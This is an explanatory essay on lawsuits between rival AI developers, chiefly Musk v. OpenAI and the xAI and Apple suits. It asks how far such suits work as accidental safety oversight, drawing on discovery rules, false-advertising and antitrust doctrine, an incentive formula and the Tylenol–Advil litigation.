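# Lawsuits between AI developers as an unplanned form of oversight

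## What competitor lawsuits are and how they expose a company's records

A competitor suit is a civil lawsuit in which a company, or someone who controls it, sues a rival. Since 2024, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and their owners have brought several, over founding promises, trade secrets and access to customers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, brought one that went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. In May 2026, jurors there watched a video of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testifying under oath. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a new AI model to skip an internal safety review.

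Murati was answering lawyers in a private dispute, but a safety regulator would have wanted the same information. Oversight means that people outside a company find out what it does and have some way of making it do better. Usually somebody sets it up for that purpose. California, for example, requires AI companies to disclose what goes into the training of their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has defended the law on appeal against a challenge from xAI, arguing that it gives the public transparency. Nobody set up lawsuits between rivals with AI safety in mind. The plaintiff (the side that sues) wants money, a weaker competitor or satisfaction in a personal dispute, and whatever the public learns about safety is a by-product. The plaintiff also chooses the questions and can stop asking them whenever a settlement looks better.

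### The companies and people involved

Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, as DW recounts. Altman runs OpenAI, Greg Brockman is its president, and Microsoft is a large investor. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and in 2023 launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, since February 2026, and news reports were calling it SpaceXAI by that September. Musk also controls X Corp., the social media company formerly called Twitter.

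According to Fortune (2026), seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, another rival, which develops the Claude models. Murati now runs an AI company too, Thinking Machines Lab, so a witness against Altman was by then also a competitor. X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the way Apple built ChatGPT into its devices, and Apple itself sued OpenAI in July 2026.

### Which lawsuits count

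Many people other than rivals also sue AI companies, and what they want affects what their lawsuits reveal. Users who say that a product injured them want compensation, so their lawyers look for what the company knew about the danger. Authors want payment for their work, or control over it. A group of anonymous programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking source code from public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and lost on appeal, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported. Shareholders care about what executives told investors. Twitter's shareholders accused Musk of defrauding them, in a case covered by Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*. Nonprofits sue to advance a cause, and they often struggle to show standing, which is a stake in the case that the law recognises. Governments enforce public rules,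 and many agencies can demand documents before they sue anyone.

In a competitor suit, the two sides want the same customers, staff or investors, so the plaintiff can gain from the defendant's trouble even without winning anything in court. For example, Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets and also named two former Apple employees, one of them now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

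Musk v. OpenAI is harder to classify. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarises the case as Musk suing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft for betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His main legal claims came from his roles as a co-founder and as a donor who gave the organisation $38 million in its first years. A donor with no AI company of his own might have made much the same argument. Musk also asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which would be unusual for someone seeking profit. But he owns a rival that stood to gain if the suit slowed OpenAI down, and OpenAI argued throughout that this was his aim.

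The case counts as a competitor suit because the definition depends on who is suing whom, not on motive, which is very hard to prove either way. Still, the case is weaker evidence about rivals in general than its fame suggests. An ordinary competitor has no founding promise to sue over, so it may be unable to get the same records.

### A civil suit, stage by stage

A suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint with the court and delivers a copy to the defendant. In the complaint, the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for relief, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Anyone can usually read it, so the public learns the accusations almost at once. But they are one side's accusations, based on what the plaintiff already knew or suspected. The plaintiff can also drop the case, as Musk did after filing a first version of his suit in a San Francisco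 state court in February 2024. He sued again in federal court that August.

The defendant can file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations, or a motion to dismiss, which roughly argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true. The grounds for dismissal that U.S. Courts lists include a lack of standing and a complaint that contains no claim the law would enforce. Defendants can also argue that the plaintiff missed the deadline for bringing a claim, called the statute of limitations. A Nebraska Supreme Court leaflet gives this as a typical defence to put in an answer.

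When a suit ends at this stage, the public sees the allegations, the lawyers' arguments and the judge's reasons, but usually very little internal information from the defendant. That happened with xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version in June with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. xAI had argued that OpenAI was seeking trade secrets when it had Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, give a presentation during recruitment. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

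A judge can also dismiss some claims in a suit and let the others continue. In May 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk v. OpenAI, dismissed Musk's claims that OpenAI had advertised falsely and breached a fiduciary duty, but let him pursue claims of fraud and unjust enrichment. Such dismissals affect which records are disclosed later, because lawyers can demand only records relevant to the remaining claims and defences.

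Those demands are part of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. A litigant can get a court order for company emails that a reporter could only ask for. The two sides argue over who will be a custodian, a person whose files the company must search, and they send each other written questions. Lawyers also take depositions, which are sworn testimony given before trial, often on video, with a court reporter producing a word-for-word transcript. Murati's video was a deposition. People outside the suit, such as former employees, may receive a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

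At first, nearly all of this material goes only to the other side's lawyers. A protective order, which is a court order limiting who may see material and how they may use it, often covers the sensitive parts. Sealing can keep a document out of the public record even after a lawyer files it with the court. Material that neither measure covers can be quite personal. Court files that Musk's lawyers disclosed in November 2025 included a private 2023 message that had nothing to do with safety. In it, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member close to Musk, whether to praise Musk in public.

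The parties can settle at any time, and most cases do settle before trial, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' guide *How Does a Lawsuit Work?*. Judges encourage settlement because trials are slow and expensive. A settlement can mean that the documents never become public. In September 2026, X Corp. and SpaceXAI resolved their claims against Apple but continued the same case against OpenAI, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. The settlement terms are confidential. OpenAI asked to see them, but a Texas federal court refused because it found them irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

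Musk v. OpenAI might also have settled before trial. Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before it began, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A settlement of the whole case would have kept Murati's video out of the courtroom.

If nobody settles, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides all or part of the case without a trial, on the grounds that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Lawyers attach emails and deposition excerpts to support the request. Outsiders may then see evidence from discovery for the first time, unless the judge seals it. If the judge grants the request in full, the suit ends without a trial.

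According to the Judicial Learning Center, "only a small percentage" of federal cases go to trial. Those that do reveal the most, because witnesses answer hostile questions in open court, where reporters can write down the answers. In a civil trial, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

Musk's trial lasted three weeks and put Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the stand. The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form put the deadline first, as The Ringer (2026) explained, so the jurors never reached the accusations themselves. The public therefore heard sworn testimony about how OpenAI's leaders behaved, but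 got no finding on whether they had done anything wrong. Disclosure depends on the testimony, so a lawsuit can reveal as much when the plaintiff loses as when the plaintiff wins.

A court could change a developer directly through the remedy it gives a winning plaintiff, which may be money, an order to stop doing something, or a declaration of each side's rights. Musk got none of the remedies he sought in his case against OpenAI and Microsoft. He wanted $150 billion from the two companies for OpenAI's charitable arm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

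The loser can appeal. Appeal judges look for legal errors in the existing record and usually take no new evidence, so an appeal tends to reveal little new about the company. They can uphold the result, which ends most cases, or send the case back for more proceedings, which may reveal more. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase in the trial court, on antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

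### Facts and effects

Most of what comes out of a lawsuit between AI companies has little to do with safety. A fact is safety-relevant if it concerns how a developer tests, releases, secures or governs its products and bears on the risk of harm to others. Murati's account of the skipped review clearly meets this definition. Brockman revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That made headlines, and one can argue that so much money affects an executive's judgement, but the figure alone doesn't show how OpenAI tests or releases a model.

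A lawsuit can reveal new facts, which were not public before the suit, or confirm facts that somebody had already reported, through sworn testimony or documents. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that Murati's allegation had already appeared in a New Yorker article about Altman, so it belongs in the confirmed group. Her testimony adds weight to the allegation because a named person repeated it at the risk of a perjury charge. It does not prove the allegation, and Altman denied on the stand that he was dishonest.

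A suit's disclosure effect is the degree to which it makes safety-relevant facts known to the public or to officials. Its disciplining effect is the degree to which the suit, or the fear of one, changes what a company does. Either can occur without the other. A trial might reveal damaging facts about a developer without changing its behavior. A company might also tighten its release checks because its lawyers worry about a future deposition, without any outsider learning of it.

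### The claim in five steps

A lawsuit between rival AI developers is useful as accidental oversight only if five conditions all hold.

1. Rivals have reason to sue. The court dockets make this the easiest step to accept. OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025. In October 2026 it told the judge in Apple's case that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files to Apple, and it asked for time to investigate and perhaps file claims of its own, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. A reason to sue over stolen files is not yet a reason to sue over safety, however.

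2. Rivals can raise matters that bear on safety. They need a legal claim that fits, and the judge has to agree that safety is relevant to it. Even in a case about a mission to benefit humanity, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was outside the scope of the trial.

3. Discovery finds safety-relevant facts. For that the suit has to survive the motion to dismiss, the facts have to exist in somebody's files or memory, and the plaintiff's lawyers have to want them.

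4. The facts reach people who can act on them, such as regulators, legislators, directors or large customers. Those people also have to be willing. California's attorney general, who had every chance to join Musk's suit, declined to in April 2025.

5. Conduct improves by more than the suits cost. Some of the cost is easy to count. OpenAI asked a judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees for the trade secret case that Lin dismissed twice, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The improvement is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done if its rival had stayed out of court.

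## The case for and against relying on rivals to enforce rules

Lawyers and economists disagreed about how far the law should rely on competitors to police each other long before AI companies began suing one another. Supporters argue that a rival understands the product, can afford good lawyers and technical experts, and is likely to notice misconduct early. They add that a rival wins customers when the misconduct comes out, so it will pay for an investigation that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund. Critics mostly accept that rivals have the knowledge and money, but they distrust the motive, because a company can profit from hurting a rival whether or not the rival has done anything wrong.

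### What competitors know

The best-known statement of the favourable view comes from a case about fruit juice. POM Wonderful sells a pomegranate-blueberry juice. Coca-Cola sold a competing blend under its Minute Maid brand, with a label that printed "pomegranate blueberry" in far larger type than the words showing that it contained five juices. The drink was 99.4% apple and grape juice, 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry. POM sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies sue rivals for false advertising. Coca-Cola answered that its label was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces a separate statute on food and drugs, and a federal appeals court agreed.

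The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co.* (2014). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the two statutes complement each other. The FDA did not approve juice labels in advance, and private parties cannot sue under the food and drug statute. The agency also acknowledged that it does not pursue every objectionable label, according to the law firm McDermott's *Competitors Can Bring Suit Against FDA-Regulated Labels*. Without competitor suits, then, some misleading labels would go unchallenged.

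Kennedy also argued that companies that compete every day know how consumers react to particular sales strategies, and may notice unfair practices sooner and more accurately than an agency does (quoted in Tushnet, 2014, *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co*). The Court expected competitors' suits to give manufacturers a reason to behave well.

Kennedy's point about rivals' knowledge of markets supports using them as enforcers, but it supports this less strongly for AI safety. POM complained that a label was misleading, not that the drink was dangerous, and anyone could read the label in a shop. AI developers can similarly test a rival's public model or read its published safety claims. But they cannot see from outside whether the rival skipped an internal review, which is the kind of fact Murati described in her deposition. They would need discovery to learn that, and they can get discovery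 only after filing a suit on grounds they can already support.

The Lanham Act also gives consumers no claim when they are tricked into buying a disappointing product, even if no competitor sues. In Kennedy's words, "the cause of action is for competitors, not consumers." He thought that consumers benefit in the end from proper enforcement, but he described the Act's purpose as protecting commercial interests and assigned public health and safety to the FDA's statute.

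### Discovery as a private subpoena

In *Discovery as Regulation*, the Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano (2020) argues more broadly that private plaintiffs partly do a regulator's job in the several fields where Congress left them most of the enforcement. They brought about 90% of federal antitrust cases each year between 1975 and 2012, for example. Federal agencies that police securities, competition and pollution can demand documents from companies by administrative subpoena, and Zambrano argues that discovery gives private plaintiffs a version of that power. He counts competitors, along with employees and consumers, as insiders who often know better than an agency what to ask for. Their demands might therefore be narrower and cheaper to meet.

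On this view, discovery can change how a company behaves. Executives who know that a hostile lawyer may read their emails have a reason to follow better procedures and record their decisions. A company's own lawyers may also find problems while preparing its defence. Zambrano retells the story of a New York lawyer who, while defending a manufacturer in a product liability case, learned enough to tell the chief executive that the company's safety and quality control systems "were a mess". Other companies can learn from the public record and change their practices before anyone sues them.

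Zambrano gives several examples. Disney's shareholders sued over decisions by its board and lost, but discovery produced more than nine thousand pages of records and transcripts. Zambrano credits that discovery with forcing the board to dismiss the chief executive and reform the company's governance. A former lifeguard sued the city of Boca Raton over sexual harassment, probably for no more than tens of thousands of dollars. The evidence showed that the city had failed to publicise its harassment policy or keep track of its supervisors. After the Supreme Court ruled for the lifeguard, employers across the country rewrote their policies. Creditors suing Argentina over unpaid debt uncovered corruption schemes that interested prosecutors and newspapers.

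These plaintiffs were shareholders, an employee and creditors, not competitors, so the examples are better evidence that discovery can change conduct than that rivals will use it well. Even the link to discovery is uncertain, because Zambrano concedes that legal bills and bad publicity may have caused some of the reforms. Zambrano also concedes that other defendants surely paid for discovery without any similar benefit to anyone, and describes the extra deterrence from discovery as almost impossible to measure.

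Sceptics also lack good data. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) points out that researchers have little reliable evidence about what happens in discovery, and that critics tend to count its costs to the parties while ignoring its benefits to everyone else. People rely instead on a few famous cases, which may be unrepresentative. Judging AI lawsuits by Musk v. OpenAI alone carries the same risk.

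Zambrano limits the theory to laws that Congress meant private plaintiffs to enforce, and says that discovery is probably less legitimate as a regulatory tool in cases under state law. The antitrust suit that X Corp. and xAI brought against Apple and OpenAI fits the theory fairly well, but Musk's suit against OpenAI fits it badly because its claims of fraud and unjust enrichment are usually matters of state law. The documents from such a case may be just as useful to the public, but the judge has less reason to allow discovery requests that go beyond the parties' dispute.

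Private plaintiffs also get records later than an agency, which can ask for them before it has decided whether anyone broke a rule. A company that sues a rival first has to survive a motion to dismiss, and xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI did not. Companies also fight more of a rival's demands than a regulator's, because they will have to deal with the regulator for years.

### Competition as a source of risk information

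A more basic problem is that only a product's maker may know how dangerous it is. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *When All Else Fails* (2006) that lawsuits over injuries are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge them. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, similarly argues that such suits can uncover facts that lead to new safety rules.

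The evidence that product liability improves safety is mixed, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*. Liability has sometimes led to new safety measures, but courts also make unpredictable awards and handle scientific uncertainty badly, which especially harms new products. That criticism matters for AI, where the products are new and experts disagree about the risks. However, most of this debate concerns suits by injured people, who have a direct interest in showing that a product is dangerous, while a rival only sometimes has that interest.

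*Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap* (Wagner, 2008) asks how a government could give rivals a stronger interest in safety. It examines US chemical law as it stood at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally needed evidence that a chemical might be risky before it could order a company to test it, but it rarely had that evidence without tests. In almost thirty years, the agency ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the about 75,000 chemicals on its inventory. Environmental groups had too little money and expertise to supply the missing data.

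Careful manufacturers could even lose by testing. They paid for the research, and any worrying result gave regulators and injury lawyers something to use against them. Customers had no good way to check a claim that one chemical was safer than another. Wagner compares this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's economic model, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling.

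Wagner proposed letting a manufacturer ask the EPA to certify that its product was significantly safer than a named competitor's and cost roughly the same. If the EPA agreed, the manufacturer could advertise the certificate for perhaps two years, and the competitor would have to state on its own label that its product was inferior. In some cases the agency might restrict or ban the worse product. Companies are reluctant to disclose bad news about their own products, but Wagner thought they would gladly disclose it about a competitor's. Some would exaggerate, but the competitor would have a full chance to reply at a formal hearing.

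Wagner's scheme is much closer to deliberate oversight than an ordinary competitor suit is, because it rewards a company only for proving a difference in safety. An AI developer that sues over stolen code wins by proving theft, so its lawyers have no particular reason to ask how the defendant tests its models.

Wagner's main example also raises a doubt about how eagerly rivals look for danger. Officials in Austin, Texas, found toxic chemicals in the sediment of a local spring and traced them upstream to a parking lot freshly coated with coal-tar sealant. Other sealants were much less toxic and no more expensive. Their makers had a lot to gain from this discovery, but the city made it. Wagner could fairly answer that the law offered those companies no special reward for finding the danger. Without a certificate, every competitor gains customers when a bad product is exposed, but only one pays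 for the research. Similarly, if one AI developer paid to uncover a flaw in another's safety testing, their competitors could gain some of the worried customers.

### Lawsuits as a way to compete

A company can also sue because its rival is doing well. The economists William Baumol and Janusz Ordover warned in 1985 that companies use antitrust law to protect themselves from competition, and Edward Snyder and Thomas Kauper examined the misuse of antitrust suits by competitors in 1991. When a company cuts its prices or brings out a better product, it hurts its competitors, who may be able to slow it down by accusing it of monopoly. Wagner saw a similar danger in the chemical proposal. A large manufacturer might file claims it expected to lose in order to exhaust a smaller one, so Wagner suggested penalties for frivolous filings. Subpoenas to outsiders can also be a form of harassment.

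Courts have developed some protection against this. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977), which arose from a slump in American bowling. Brunswick was one of the two largest makers of bowling equipment and had sold much of it on credit. In seven years it took over 222 bowling centres that could not pay. Competing centres in Colorado, New York and New Jersey sued, saying that a very large company had entered a market of small businesses. But they sought as damages the extra profits they would have made if Brunswick had let the failing centres close. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, which the trial court roughly tripled under antitrust law.

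The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the plaintiffs could not recover damages, because their real complaint was that Brunswick had kept their competitors in business. To win damages, a plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", meaning a loss of the type that antitrust law exists to prevent, caused by what makes the defendant's conduct illegal. The Court repeated an earlier statement that antitrust law exists for "the protection of competition, not competitors". In Cargill v. Monfort (1986), the Court required private plaintiffs to show a threat of the same type of injury to get an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

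The antitrust injury rule blocks some suits that would only protect a company from competition, but it probably also blocks some that would be useful for safety. Suppose an AI developer skips its safety tests, releases a model two months early and takes a rival's customers. The rival has lost money because of conduct that the public would want to know about. But an early release gives customers more choice, at least in the short run, so the loss is unlikely to count as antitrust injury. The rival would need a different claim, and it might have one under the Lanham Act if the developer had advertised the tests it skipped.

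The law professor Lillian BeVier questioned in 1992 whether false-advertising suits by competitors were a good way to protect consumers from deception. A company has a reason to sue over any advertisement that takes its customers, even a true one, but much less reason to sue over a falsehood that helps its whole industry. POM's interests happened to match those of shoppers, because the label that threatened its sales could also mislead them. Lawsuits between drug makers are a harder test because the disputed claims can concern safety.

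Zambrano offers several replies to the complaint about selfish plaintiffs. One is that lawyers who get paid only if they win or settle will usually avoid weak cases, because they want to make a profit. Another is that public officials have selfish motives too. An agency may chase large penalties because they look good to legislators, or it may become too friendly with the industry it regulates. A fair comparison between private plaintiffs and agencies would therefore count the agencies' faults as well.

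The point about agencies is a good one and applies equally to AI. The point about lawyers doesn't help much here, because a large AI company can pay its lawyers whether it wins or loses, and may profit from a case it expects to lose.

### When a suit pays the plaintiff and when it pays the public

In 1997, as Zambrano reports, the economist Steven Shavell argued that a plaintiff's private gain from suing can be larger than the benefit to society, which leads to too many lawsuits, and that limits on discovery might be one remedy. There can also be too few lawsuits. A suit that would deter a lot of harm may be worth bringing even when it costs more than the amount in dispute, but a plaintiff who has to pay those costs may not bring it.

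A simple formula shows how this works for rivals. A company that cares only about money sues when

pD + B > C

Here p is the plaintiff's chance of winning, D is the award if it wins, and C is its own legal cost. B is its commercial gain from the suit apart from any award, for example because the defendant has to delay a product or suffers embarrassing headlines.

As an invented example, suppose a plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning $50 million and the case will cost it $15 million. The expected award is $5 million, so with no other commercial gain, the company would lose $10 million on average by suing and would not sue. If delaying its rival is worth $20 million, the total expected gain rises to $25 million and the company sues. Suing is worthwhile whenever the delay is worth more than $10 million.

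The formula omits the value of safety information to the public. The table uses the same invented figures to show the results when that information is worth nothing and when it is worth $500 million.

| | Information worth nothing to the public | Information worth $500 million to the public |
|---|---|---|
| B = $0 | No suit, and the public loses nothing | No suit, and the public misses valuable facts |
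| B = $20 million | A suit with no safety benefit | A suit that may reveal valuable facts |

The $50 million award matters less to society than to the plaintiff because it mostly moves money from one company to another, while the legal work uses up resources on both sides. If the defendant also spends $15 million, the suit must produce more than $30 million in public benefits to be worthwhile, ignoring the court's own costs and any harm from the delay. The company's decision to sue is almost no evidence of whether the benefits will be that large.

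The example also shows why a weak case can be worth filing. With B at $20 million and costs at $15 million, the plaintiff comes out ahead even with no chance of winning. Making losers pay legal fees deters such suits only if the fees are large. A 90% chance of paying $1 million, the sum OpenAI sought from xAI, would add $0.9 million to the plaintiff's expected costs, too little to stop it from suing. The penalty would have to exceed about $11 million.

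Rule makers can change these incentives in other ways. *Civil Procedure as the Regulation of Externalities* (2022) argues that the goals of court procedure all concern externalities, the costs and benefits that a lawsuit creates for other people. For instance, a rule about who pays for discovery changes C, and a rule about what the public may see can change B.

Defenders of competitor suits have a good answer to the claim that B has nothing to do with safety. If customers care about safety, evidence of careless testing will embarrass a developer and send business to its rivals, so the plaintiff's private gain would rise with the public value of what it finds. This is probably the best hope for accidental oversight. But private gain is only loosely related to public value. An executive's fortune makes headlines, while a gap in a technical test might matter more but interest few readers. A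 plaintiff can also gain from delaying a rival's product without finding anything. And if the facts are embarrassing enough, the defendant may pay more to keep them secret than the plaintiff could earn by publishing them.

### Practices that rivals share

Rivals have a reason to keep quiet about bad practices they share. Suppose two AI developers both give their safety testers only a few days with each new model. Either could raise this in a lawsuit against the other, but the defendant could then demand the plaintiff's testing records, or file a countersuit as OpenAI did against Musk. Zambrano notes that because each side can impose costs on the other, both have a reason to limit discovery. That saves money, but a plaintiff may also avoid asking the questions it would least like to answer itself.

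The formula can include this by subtracting R, the plaintiff's expected loss from retaliation:

pD + B − R > C

If R is $12 million in the invented example, the expected gain falls from $25 million to $13 million. That is less than the $15 million cost, so the company no longer sues. It might instead sue over something else, such as stolen files, where its own record is cleaner.

Wagner expected something like this among chemical makers. They might have an unwritten understanding not to involve regulators, although Wagner thought it more likely that they would find the claims too expensive for an uncertain reward. They might also fear that the accused company would retaliate by finding unknown hazards in the accuser's products, which could lead to injury claims.

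Lawsuits between competitors are better at exposing a company that behaves worse than its rivals, and may do little about a standard that is too low across the industry. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator would often care most about a bad practice that every company shares.

Mutual silence can still break down. A developer that tests unusually well has less to fear from questions about testing and may want to advertise the difference. Someone with a personal grudge may accept a large risk of retaliation. Evidence of a shared practice can also turn up in a case about something else, since emails about a disputed contract may also discuss a rushed release. Wagner's plan addressed the problem more directly by letting cities and nonprofits file claims when competitors would not. Such claims are harder to bring in American courts, because an outsider generally needs standing.

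### Bad motives and good evidence

Even if Musk sued only to slow OpenAI down, as OpenAI argued, that would not make the evidence false. An internal email showing that a company released a model before finishing its tests is the same evidence whether a rival, a regulator or a journalist obtained it, and the company cannot rebut it simply by criticizing the plaintiff's motives.

The plaintiff's motive affects which emails the public sees. Lawyers pick the most damaging sentence in a long exchange and leave out the reply in which someone fixed the problem. They also choose and pay their own expert witnesses, whose opinions deserve more suspicion than a document the defendant wrote before the lawsuit. An ordinary witness's credibility depends most on their own interest in the outcome. Murati's position at a competing company is a reason to look for other evidence that supports her account, but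 not to dismiss it.

Courts usually guard against selective evidence by letting the other side respond. A defendant can produce the rest of the email exchange, question the plaintiff's experts and call its own witnesses. Wagner relied on the same process to catch exaggerated claims about chemicals. The process works best when a case reaches a hearing or trial, but most lawsuits end sooner.

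## Lawsuits over whether a rival's safety claims are true

False advertising suits are the most likely of all competitor suits to help with safety, because the judge may have to decide whether a company told the truth about its product. The plaintiff's lawyers then have good reason to look for evidence of danger. Drug companies have sued each other over advertising claims for decades, and the judges' opinions describe the evidence in detail.

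### What the plaintiff has to prove

Most of these plaintiffs sue under the Lanham Act, as POM Wonderful did against Coca-Cola. They must show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising or promotion. The statement must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy, and must have harmed the plaintiff or be likely to.

In *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc.* (2005), the federal judge Denny Chin explained that an advertisement can break this law in two ways. If it is literally false, the plaintiff doesn't need to show how the public understood it. If it is literally true but misleading, the plaintiff usually needs a survey showing that many consumers took away a false message. Courts have accepted 20% as enough.

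The burden of proof also depends on whether the advertiser mentions tests. If a company says only that its mouthwash works better than floss, a rival has to produce evidence that it doesn't, and pointing out that the company has no evidence is not enough. But if the company says that clinical studies prove the mouthwash works better, which lawyers call an establishment claim, the rival only has to show that the studies were not reliable enough to support the conclusion with reasonable certainty.

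This rule could lead cautious lawyers for AI developers to prefer vague safety claims, even though specific ones are more useful to customers. A developer that calls its model "safe" is hard to sue, but if it says testing proved its model safer than a competitor's, the competitor can challenge that claim in court.

In Lexmark v. Static Control, the Supreme Court settled who can sue over false advertising. Lexmark fitted some of its printer cartridges with microchips that disabled them once they were empty, and Static Control made a chip that let other companies refurbish them. Lexmark sued for copyright infringement. Static Control countersued, arguing that Lexmark's false or misleading advertising had hurt its sales and reputation, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* The Court ruled 9–0 in March 2014 that Static Control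 could pursue this claim, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.*

Under the Lexmark test, the deception must directly injure the plaintiff's commercial interest in its sales or reputation. The law firm Patterson Belknap notes that this happens when deceived customers withhold their business from the plaintiff. The two companies don't have to compete directly, as Truth in Advertising's *Lanham Act Gets Makeover* points out, but deceived customers can't sue under the Act.

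An AI developer could sue if it lost customers to a rival that lied about its safety tests. A company that tests AI models might also have a claim if a developer falsely disparaged its work.

### Tylenol against Advil

In the 1980s, American Home Products, which sold the painkiller Advil (ibuprofen), and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary McNeil, which sold Tylenol (acetaminophen, also called paracetamol), accused each other of false advertising. The trial took four weeks. Twenty-two witnesses testified in court and 37 more by deposition, and the exhibits filled eight file drawers. In *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson* (1987), Judge William Conner admitted that he had read only the exhibits the parties thought important enough to cite.

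The main dispute was over a table that McNeil distributed to doctors. It listed 17 possible side effects of aspirin, ibuprofen and Extra-Strength Tylenol. Small footnotes explained that a check mark meant the side effect occurred, however often, and an asterisk meant it was relatively rare. Ibuprofen had 16 check marks, aspirin 13 and Tylenol one, so a hurried doctor could easily conclude that ibuprofen was the most dangerous of the three.

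The court looked at thirteen double-blind studies of dizziness, headaches and other nervous system effects, seven of them sponsored by McNeil. Taken together, the studies showed ibuprofen doing slightly better than both acetaminophen and a placebo. Conner found no statistically significant difference between the drugs, which made this part of the table false. Ibuprofen was harder on the stomach than acetaminophen but much gentler than aspirin, so giving it the same marks as aspirin was misleading. Conner found the table correct on allergic reactions, prolonged bleeding and interactions with other drugs.

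The table also left out liver damage, which acetaminophen can cause in large overdoses or in chronic alcoholics. McNeil replied that the Lanham Act does not require advertisers to list their products' disadvantages. Conner thought this was probably true of most products, but not of a table that doctors would read as a complete safety comparison. He wrote that when health is at risk, "advertisers must be held to a higher standard of commercial ethics."

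McNeil's internal records were damaging. In one memo, a manager described the campaign's goal as achieving "ibuprofen's unsafe positioning" by linking the drug's side effects to aspirin's. McNeil had also asked the FDA to require warnings about ulcers and kidney problems on over-the-counter ibuprofen. A few months after that effort failed, McNeil praised ibuprofen's safety record in a confidential application to sell its own version. A journalist would have struggled to get either the memo or the application. But the FDA already had the application, so it learned less from the lawsuit than the public did.

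Conner found that McNeil had broken the law in seven ways and American Home Products in three. American Home Products had falsely claimed that Advil interacted with fewer drugs than acetaminophen, and had cited "data on file" that it never produced. Conner decided to issue an injunction against the offending advertisements but doubted a trial over damages would be worth the cost.

Each company pointed out the dangers that were worse in its rival's drug. American Home Products raised liver damage, and McNeil raised stomach ulcers. Because the two drugs had different weaknesses, the court heard about both risks. In 2009 the FDA required stronger label warnings about liver damage from acetaminophen and stomach bleeding from ibuprofen and similar drugs. That was 22 years after the ruling, so the lawsuit probably contributed little to the change.

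The case also shows how badly experts can behave when litigants pay them. Both companies surveyed doctors about an advertisement that showed a rotten apple, and each survey's results favored the company that sponsored it. Conner wrote that the people who drafted the questions were "more likely knaves than fools" and placed little or no reliance on either survey.

When Pfizer later took over Advil, it also took on a court-approved settlement from the painkiller suits that banned certain comparisons with Tylenol. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2016) reports in *Pfizer Inc. v. McNeil-PPC, Inc., 183 F. Supp. 3d 491* that a court applied this ban to newer versions of Advil for infants and children. A lawsuit can therefore restrict a company's claims for decades, although a ban this old might also keep useful comparisons from parents.

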